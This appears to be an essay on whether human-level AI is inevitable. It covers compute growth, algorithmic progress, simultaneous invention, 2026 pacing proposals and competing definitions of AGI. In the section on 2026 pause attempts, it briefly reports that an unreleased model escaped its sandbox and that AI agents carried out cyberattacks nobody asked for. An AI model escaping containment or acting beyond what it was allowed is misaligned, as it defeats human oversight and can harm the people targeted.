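Doubling labour, which here includes work done by AI, multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute so that the extra workers can test their ideas, progress doubles. In that case, AI labour alone accounts for less than half of the speed-up. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong incentives to expand its research compute and infers that it did so, but the redactions make this hard to test. METR's finding about training compute does not refute his argument, because experiments are a separate use of chips.

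Much of the disagreement about what happens next is about the exponents in this formula. If experiments need ever more computing, AI researchers will have to wait for chips, and hardware growth will continue to limit how fast AI improves. If they don't, AI could improve its own algorithms on existing chips, with each advance making the next one quicker. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion. It would confirm the claim that the programs will be found, but past a certain point it would make further hardware growth unnecessary.

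Forecasters often frame the question in terms of a ratio, *r*, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If *r* is above 1, doubling research effort more than doubles efficiency. The same chips can then run more than twice as much AI research, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

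*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns at Anthropic. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so METR could not observe what would happen if that growth stopped. The transformer result gives a reason to expect that progress would slow. If the best inventions show their value only in larger models, past growth in computing power inflated the measured gains, and *r* is lower than it looks. Josephson argues that researchers need large experiments even to recognise such inventions.

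Davidson (2026) accepts the point in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* but thinks the effect is small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the true gain is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because compute grew only threefold between the two measurements, whereas the comparison with the LSTM spans many powers of ten.

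Davidson's conclusion depends on companies measuring their progress every few months, as he guesses they do, and on the real numbers resembling his invented ones. He has asked the companies to publish how their newest algorithms perform at last year's scale.

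## Whether the outcome depends on particular companies

The hardware argument concludes that the outcome does not depend on any particular company. How plausible this is depends on how much of the AI industry one imagines removing. If only OpenAI were missing, its rivals would remain. If there were no AI start-ups at all, there would still be Google, Microsoft, universities and governments, which might have used the same knowledge differently. If nobody had organised an effort to build general AI, there would still be fast computers and whatever scattered researchers did with them. In any of these cases, human-level AI might never arrive, or it might arrive later or in a different form, such as a military secret instead of a product.

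### Simultaneous invention

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention needs able people, whom every large population has, and earlier ideas to build on. Once those ideas exist, somebody is likely to combine them.

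The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that even a discovery credited to one person usually had others working toward it, who stopped when they learned it had been made. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 discoveries made independently by more than one person, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three.

Those numbers are less reassuring than they look. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries in 1963 to apples that blindfolded people pick at random. If each ripe discovery attracts an average of μ successful discoverers, the chance that exactly *k* people make it is

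P(k) = μᵏ e^(−μ) / k!

On this model, the ratio of discoveries made independently by three people to those made by two is μ/3. Merton's ratio is 51/179, or 0.285, so μ is about 0.85. The chance that nobody else makes a given person's discovery is then e^(−0.85), or 43 per cent. Merton would reply that some people who would have made the same discovery stopped early, and he may be right. But a substitute can also be slow, since in about a third of his cases the discoveries were ten or more years apart.

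Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil apply this history to AI in their essay *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025). They founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. They compare civilisation to a stream running into a valley, not a ship with a captain, and argue that people discover technologies in an order they don't choose. As evidence, they cite simultaneous inventions and the Americas, where societies cut off from the Old World also developed farming, cities and states. They conclude that somebody will build AI that can replace human labour, because it would give its users an overwhelming economic advantage, and that the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to do so.

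The American example supports the claim that farming and cities were likely to appear somewhere, but it doesn't show when. Some of these developments came thousands of years apart, and in 1492 the Americas still had no iron smelting or wheeled transport. Mechanize's founders also have a commercial interest in their conclusion, though that doesn't make it false.

### One company missing

Recent results in AI look much like Merton's multiples. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption that solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Anthropic published its own refutation that month. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), an internal model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model can't have copied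 the published proof.

Rivals also catch up quickly in general ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model whose parameters anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

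If OpenAI had never existed, though, the delay could have been longer than these gaps. A follower learns from the leader which methods work, hires its staff and can train on its models' answers. Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI, Kimi's developer, of using fake accounts to train on the answers of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, where several of them led the development of GPT-3. But without OpenAI, its researchers, chips and investors would have gone elsewhere, which would have shortened the delay.

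The probability that at least one developer builds human-level AI depends on how closely the developers' chances are linked. Suppose five developers each have a 50 per cent chance of building it by some date. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent. Now suppose they all face the same remaining problems, which are equally likely to be easy or hard. Each developer has a 90 per cent chance of success if the problems are easy and a 10 per cent chance if they are hard. Each still has a 50 per cent chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds falls to about 70 per cent.

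| | All five developers | One missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 97% | 94% |
| Shared obstacles | 70% | 67% |

Shared obstacles make success much less certain, but with or without them, removing one developer lowers the chance of success by only three percentage points. It is therefore much safer to claim that no single company is necessary than that human-level AI is inevitable.

One company can still change the form that AI takes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic grew out of his belief that such a company could make the overall risk from AI lower than it would otherwise be. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the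 field". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) gives that drawback more weight in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that by racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), Anthropic leads others to race as well. Neither writer can show what the other companies would have done without Anthropic, but both accounts imply that its existence affects when AI arrives as well as how safely companies build it.

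### All start-ups missing

Evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic can replace each other doesn't show much about a world with neither. DeepMind, founded in 2010, and OpenAI, founded in 2015, set out to build general AI when few established companies would have called that a goal. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI was founded partly to ensure that Google had competition.

The most important idea came from Google, whose researchers published the transformer in 2017. OpenAI used it for the first GPT in 2018 and kept enlarging the design. GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the first GPT. Google used transformers mostly to improve products such as search and translation. It announced a fluent chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021, but did not offer the public a general chatbot until March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

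In June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned colleagues in an email that the company was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. Microsoft responded the next month by investing $1 billion in OpenAI, a start-up. The email later became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google.

Established companies were also building large models. In June 2020, Google published a translation model with 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3, which had come out only a month earlier, too recently for Google to have been imitating it. Google had the design, the chips and the staff, so it would probably have built language models of GPT-3's size within a year or two of OpenAI.

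Without start-ups, Google would have had less reason to keep increasing its spending. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, then more than doubled by 2025, after ChatGPT's success made chatbots look like both a market and a threat. Larger budgets account for most of the growth in training compute. If budgets had only doubled every two years, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would not have happened until about 2041, by the calculation given earlier. A delay that long seems unlikely, because an incumbent would eventually have noticed how useful chatbots were, but a delay of a few years is plausible. The technology might then have reached people first as a feature of search engines and office software.

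### No organised effort

If no company, laboratory or government were trying to build general AI, small groups could still make discoveries, as three people at the University of Toronto did when they built AlexNet with two gaming graphics cards. But a group that small couldn't pay for the training runs that followed.

If price-performance has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2020, a dollar now buys about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and repeating Astra's training would cost roughly $900 million. At the same rate, the cost would fall to $1 million in about 2043 and to $10,000 in about 2055. Both dates would be later without an AI industry, since chips have improved so quickly partly because AI companies buy so many.

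Cheap hardware also wouldn't supply the programs. Somebody would have to find the methods that made Astra possible, collect its training data, and test the results on machines that nobody had bought for that purpose. The nearest real example is the period from 1960 to 1990, when, according to Moravec, computers got much faster but AI researchers worked on slow machines. Human-level AI might still arrive in such a world, but we couldn't predict when from the growth of computing power.

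### Technologies that people have restrained

If an organised effort is necessary, the people making it could stop or slow down together. Chalmers counted this among the "defeaters" he excluded from his forecast. Mechanize's founders think a joint stop or slowdown is close to impossible for a technology this valuable.

People have restrained some technologies. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although biologists cloned a sheep in 1996. Most countries have renounced biological weapons. But few people would buy a human clone, and biological weapons are hard to use without endangering one's own side. In contrast, each step in developing AI is profitable.

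Grace's *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) gives cases that are harder for the inevitability view to explain. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. American utilities started building almost no nuclear reactors between the late 1970s and 2013, while France built enough to supply most of its electricity, and China is still building them. So a country can forgo a very valuable technology for decades, but others may go ahead with it.

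AI is easier to restrain than most technologies in one respect, because the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. This advantage shrinks as algorithms improve. Repeating Astra's training on 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, would take about 75 years. If algorithmic progress continues at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, then three years from now training an equally capable model will take a thousandth of the computing power, and the same chips could do it in 27 days. A lasting limit would therefore have to cover research into better algorithms, or allow less and less computing power over time.

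### The attempts of 2026

Several AI leaders proposed slowing down in 2026. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded favourably.

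By December these and related steps had bound people to very little:

| Step | Date in 2026 | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | September | Anthropic has promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September | Nothing, because Congress has not passed it |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | No legal duty; six companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
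| OpenAI's proposal for common limits | November | Nothing, because developers have not agreed on a limit |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 30 November | Anthropic has promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research in its first 14 days |
| Altman and Brockman's ceiling on superintelligence | 30 November | Nothing |

The most far-reaching proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development.

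The White House accord concerns safety checks, and none of its four layers of control limits how fast a company may develop AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), President Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

Anthropic's promised wait of 14 days is well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends, as The Straits Times notes in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The mathematician Olle Häggström harshly criticizes the promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Waiting 14 days each time would then add at most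 84 days, compared with 12 to 18 months if each wait were as long as Amodei recommends. The real delay would be shorter, because older models could still be used for the research in the meantime.

Anthropic's other, larger concession was to postpone pretraining its next model from November to January. It used part of that time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), OpenAI has also disclosed that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It released Astra the same month. These pauses show that a company can choose to delay its own models, but not that the field as a whole slowed. A six-week delay can easily have little effect on the field's pace when rivals are a few months apart.

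A limit that every developer accepted could do more. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but expect companies to find ways around it. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have an infinitely bad score but could still be extremely capable. Companies could also keep improving post-training. They would also keep discovering better pretraining methods that the limit barred them from using, so a leak or a change of policy could release several months' progress at once.

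Getting everyone to agree is the harder problem. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would raise the limit as they became more confident in safety, but Altman and Brockman have not explained who would enforce it. An earlier Anthropic proposal for a pause required leading laboratories in several countries to stop together, with a way to verify that they had. Fudan University concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part.

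These conditions fit the fifth premise fairly well. The companies expect that if one of them stops alone, the others will carry on. But they also describe a way the outcome depends on people's decisions. Karpf argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. The history of nuclear power supports his argument as it applies to one country, but no country has yet tested this with AI.

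### Multiplying the obstacles

Mechanize's founders expect a way round every obstacle. At the opposite extreme, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, treated every obstacle as one that the world must clear. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy and used its demanding definition of AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They also required that it be in use on a large scale by 2043. They listed ten necessary events and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

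| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| People build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enough | 46% |
| Human regulation does not derail it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not derail it | 70% |
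| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Economic depression does not derail it | 95% |

The first five events have a joint probability of 1.1 per cent. Accounting for the five possible derailments lowers this to 0.4 per cent, a reduction by a factor of only 2.7.

The method is valid if each probability takes the earlier events into account, because the chance of A and B is the chance of A times the chance of B given A. The usual objection is that people find this very hard to do. Yudkowsky calls the resulting mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, the statistician Nate Silver estimated in 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had divided the route to the nomination into six stages and given Trump about an even chance at each. A candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than the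 forecaster thought, so the chances at later stages should rise.

The earlier model with five developers also applies to five steps that must all succeed. Suppose each step has a 50 per cent chance. If the steps are independent, all five succeed 3 per cent of the time. Now suppose the problems are equally likely to be easy, giving each step a 90 per cent chance, or hard, giving each a 10 per cent chance. All five then succeed 30 per cent of the time. A careful forecaster who estimated each step's chance given that the earlier ones had succeeded would enter about 50, 82, 89, 90 and 90 per cent. Shared causes therefore make it less certain that at least one developer succeeds, but more likely that all the necessary steps do.

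Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection and acknowledged that any method that multiplies ten probabilities "is almost fated to produce low odds". They replied that their probabilities were conditional, and that they had assumed, for example, much faster construction of chip factories and a higher risk of war in a world close to AGI. They therefore didn't overlook the problem, but their reply doesn't show that they adjusted enough for it. If AI already costs less than $25 an hour to run, it probably needs little computing power or runs on very efficient chips, and either would make it easier to produce enough chips. A 46 per cent chance of producing enough still looks low.

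Events since 2023 have most undermined the estimates for learning and running costs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI could quickly acquire skills that take people years of trial and error. Reinforcement learning now lets many copies of a model practise at once, which has largely removed this doubt for work such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but not for jobs whose results take years to appear.

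The 16 per cent for running costs came largely from an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Carlsmith's central figure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed that AGI might need 10,000 times less than a brain, but capable models already need less than that. For example, when about 870 people share a rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6, each gets less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Using AI for hard work is still expensive. OpenAI's typical researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day, and nobody has established how many people's work that replaces.

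The remaining events are still uncertain, since the world has no cheap general-purpose robots and could suffer a war, a pandemic or a depression before 2043. If the probabilities for algorithms, learning and running costs all rose to 100 per cent and the others stayed the same, the overall probability would be 10 per cent. Most of the remaining doubt would be about robots, factories and politics, which matter for putting AI to work everywhere but not for building it. Human-level AI that works only on computers, at whatever price, needs just the first two events, and even the paper puts their joint probability at 24 per cent before allowing for derailment.

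## What AGI and human level are taken to mean

The definition of AGI can greatly affect estimates of how likely it is. Leaving derailments aside, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures imply that AGI by 2043 is more than twenty times as likely if the definition doesn't require it to run cheaply, come with good robots or be in wide use.

Whether an AI counts as "human-level" depends on which people it must match, at which tasks and under what conditions. It also depends on whether the AI is judged on the skills it already has or on its ability to learn new ones.

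### Four open choices

The choice of comparison group matters most for skills that few people have. Suppose one adult in twenty can write computer programs, and a language model writes them better than half of those who can. The model is at the 50th percentile of programmers but the 97.5th percentile of all adults, because it also beats the 95 per cent who can't program.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have compared AI with different groups of people. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) used only adults who have the relevant skill, so a comparison of English writing leaves out people who can't read English. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) proposed a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Some definitions are much stricter. One in *Stop treating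 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to beat the smartest people at every cognitive skill. Matching a whole organisation would be a higher standard still, since people working together can solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

Which tasks count is equally unsettled. A pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so it is superhuman if arithmetic is the only task. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) describes how the usual list of tasks has shrunk. At first it covered anything a person can do, including making coffee or fixing a car. Later it covered only what a person can do at a computer, and more recently only most of the economically valuable computer tasks.

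The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI in 2022: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating a mathematical proof from ordinary language into symbols. AI has advanced much further on some of these than on others. A language model can't cook without a robot, but Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI published a model's solutions to ten open mathematics problems, along with proofs that a computer can check.

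Whether a system counts as human-level can depend on the cost, speed, reliability, tools and supervision assumed in the comparison. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra could work independently for 12 hours if it had to succeed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it had to succeed 80 per cent of the time. Its score on one set of problems varied by up to 37 percentage points depending on the interface. An older OpenAI model, o3, solved visual puzzles for about $30 each in an efficient mode and $3,000 in a less efficient one. Burnell and colleagues would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, but they concede that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

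Chess illustrates the difference between skill and the ability to learn. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter pointed out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers rewrote it. They also asked whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns faster but can do much less, so the answer depends on whether one compares skill or the ability to learn.

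### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud was the first person known to have used the term "artificial general intelligence" in writing. It appeared in his 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which was about how new technologies might set off arms races and wars. He meant AI that equals or surpasses the human brain "in complexity and speed", can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can be used "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a person's intelligence. His examples included running a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle.

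Gubrud's test is whether the machine can replace a person in a job, including jobs that involve heavy equipment. He said such a machine need not be conscious or resemble a brain, which is in some tension with his requirement that it match the brain's complexity. He also relied on the hardware argument, citing Moravec and writing that, by simple extrapolation, computers would overtake brains, for the same money, within a few decades.

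Hardly anyone noticed the term, and other people soon coined it again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions, and Legg proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel preferred it to "strong AI" because that name would imply all existing AI was "weak", which seemed insulting, and because philosophers already used it for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. He learned of Gubrud's paper a few years later.

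The book defined AGI as AI that has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems that were unknown when its makers built it. This definition sets no human standard. Legg's own definition, as Morris and colleagues report it, describes a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, so it uses people as the standard and leaves out physical work.

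### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter tried to define intelligence precisely. They compared psychologists' definitions and concluded that the common element was "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them with an observation and a reward. In one example, the Two Coins Game, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes the guess.

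*Universal Intelligence* combines an agent's results in all such environments into one number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

Here π is the agent and V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, which may not exceed 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter justified this by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

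Suppose there were only two environments, a coin game that takes 3 bits to describe and chess, which takes 10 (real descriptions would be much longer). Deep Blue gets the full reward of 1 at chess and nothing in the coin game, so it scores 2^−10, or about 0.001. A very simple program that remembers which guesses have been rewarded gets 0.5 in the coin game and nothing at chess. It scores 0.5 × 2^−3, or about 0.06, which is 64 times as high. Legg and Hutter expected the same ranking on the full measure, because Deep Blue can't exploit even the most obvious patterns outside chess.

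Nobody can calculate the full measure, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method can find the shortest program that describes each one. A shorter program may still be running, and we can't always tell whether it will ever finish. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating the score by testing an agent on a random sample of environments.

The lengths also depend on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for chess, chess would count as simple and Deep Blue would do well. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, but expected the choice among simple languages to make little difference for highly capable agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects their appeal to Occam's razor.

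The weights also make it hard to use the measure to recognise human-level AI. If medicine took 100 bits more to describe than the coin game, it would count about 10³⁰ times less, so excelling at any single complex human activity hardly affects the score. Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score very highly, since much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory input. Legg told The World of Intelligence (2005), a magazine, that they were not trying to define intelligence in the human sense. The measure also ignores how much compute an agent needs. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, would need an unlimited amount.

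### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI more practically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system must do better than people, not just match them, and must work without close supervision. It can work in any way, and it needs to be able to learn only where a job requires it.

Morris and colleagues liked the emphasis on results but objected that some parts of intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional understanding, may have no clear price. They also thought that a definition based on economic value might require a system to be in use. A machine could be capable of most jobs and still earn nothing because the law forbade its use. OpenAI's charter doesn't specify whether physical work counts, but they guessed that it is excluded, because OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021.

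The word "most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and each would give a different date. The work that counts as valuable may also change. Companies once paid people to do arithmetic all day, but that work lost nearly all its market value when calculators took over. If AI does the same to other work, the work that still commands a high price will increasingly be what AI can't do, so AI could keep falling short of this standard even as it improved. Fixing the list of jobs as of a particular date, such as 2018, would prevent the standard from shifting in this way.

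Other economic definitions measure effects instead of abilities. METR cites one that requires the world economy to grow by 10 per cent. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months. AI is not yet good at this kind of work. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave carelessly, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months.

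### Efficiency in learning

François Chollet, a computer scientist then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence, because developers who know the task in advance can achieve any level of skill by writing their own knowledge into the program or giving it unlimited training data. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking account of what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the test differs from the practice. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and practise for the same time, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

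His measure of how far the test differs from the practice is

generalisation difficulty = H(S | T) / H(S)

S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and T is the shortest program that does perfectly during practice. H(S) is the length of S in bits, and H(S | T) is the number of bits needed to turn T into S. If S takes 1,000 bits and T already passes the test, the difficulty is 0. If turning T into S takes 800 bits, the difficulty is 0.8.

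A calculator and Deep Blue have no intelligence by this definition, because their designers supplied all their skill. A language model acquires skills, but from an enormous amount of text. H is the same uncomputable quantity as Legg and Hutter's K, so Chollet also needed a practical substitute. He designed ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured squares on a grid. The puzzles avoid language and rely only on knowledge that people seem to have from birth, about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry.

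The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that there was nothing general about such a specific and weird test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the same objection more fully, arguing that a definition based so closely on one kind of puzzle may measure only aptitude for it. It also warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems pass trivially.

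### DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions of AGI and replaced the single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance has six levels. Generality is either narrow (a clearly defined task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills).

| Level | Performance needed |
|---|---|
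| 0, No AI | None |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone |

In 2023, *Levels of AGI* rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Level 1 general systems. These models wrote short essays and simple programs as well as a competent adult, but were weaker at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best Go players, was rated Level 4, but as a narrow system.

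Morris and colleagues' placement of calculators conflicts with their first principle, which is to judge what a system can do and ignore how it does it. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so by that principle it belongs at Level 5 of the grid's narrow column. They put it at Level 0 because it isn't AI, which is a judgement about how it works.

A system's level is the minimum it achieves on most tasks. If "most" means more than half, a model that beats everyone at 50 tasks out of 100 and only matches an unskilled person at the rest is at Level 1. A model that matches the median skilled adult at 51 tasks and fails completely at the other 49 is at Level 2, "Competent AGI", even though few employers would choose it over the first. DeepMind's 2026 framework avoids this by examining ten mental faculties separately and treating a serious weakness in any one as important.

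The grid has only two values for generality, although generality varies at least as much as performance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism and proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

### Whether AGI has already arrived

The main definitions settle the four open choices differently:

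| Definition | People | Tasks | Terms | Skill or learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | Whoever would otherwise do the job | Industrial and military | The brain's speed or better | Both |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Not specified | A variety of complex problems | Some self-control | Both |
| Legg and Hutter | None | Every computable environment | Unlimited compute | Learning, judged by its results |
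| OpenAI's charter | Not specified | Most economically valuable work | High autonomy | Skill |
| Chollet | People with only inborn knowledge | New tasks within a stated range | Equal knowledge and practice | Learning |
| DeepMind's levels | Adults with the skill | Most cognitive tasks | Demonstrated ability, even if not in use | Both |

People can therefore agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Morris and colleagues placed several older definitions on their scale. They put Legg's at Level 2 and OpenAI's at Level 4. The loosest, at Level 1, comes from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University, who argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI.

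Agüera y Arcas and Norvig held that generality is what matters. The models of 2023 could discuss almost any subject in many languages, handle images as well as text, and pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. He argues that predicting the next word well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. People can lose their language to brain damage and still play chess, but he thinks that language and reasoning are not cleanly separate in a language model.

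In a February 2026 comment in Nature, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego similarly argued that AI is already generally intelligent by reasonable standards, including Alan Turing's. They reasoned that general intelligence can't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either.

Morris and colleagues replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that breadth isn't enough if a model is unreliable at most of the tasks it attempts. They were right about the models of 2023, and mathematics was one of their examples. Their reply is much weaker now that AI solves open mathematics problems and produces proofs that a computer can check. The better objections to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concern learning and originality.

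One objection is that language models need far too much data. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read much less. Someone who took in a word every second, day and night, for thirty years would reach about a billion words. Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, some 15,000 times as many. The comparison is a little unfair, because people also learn by seeing and touching, and evolution prepared their brains. The objection is decisive under Chollet's definition but hardly matters under OpenAI's, because an employer doesn't mind how much a worker has read unless the job involves something about which little has been written.

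The failure to learn on the job is more serious, because nearly every definition requires it in some form. Running a model doesn't change its parameters, so it doesn't accumulate experience as an employee does. It can keep notes, but it has to read them again each time. Huxiu gives an example from ARC Prize, which runs Chollet's tests. Astra had to work out how to win unfamiliar games without knowing the rules. It invented its own notation to track each game, and on 96 per cent of the levels it needed fewer moves than the median person. Then it discarded the notation and started the next game from nothing. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* also lists continual learning and lasting memory among the abilities that researchers most often think scaling alone won't provide.

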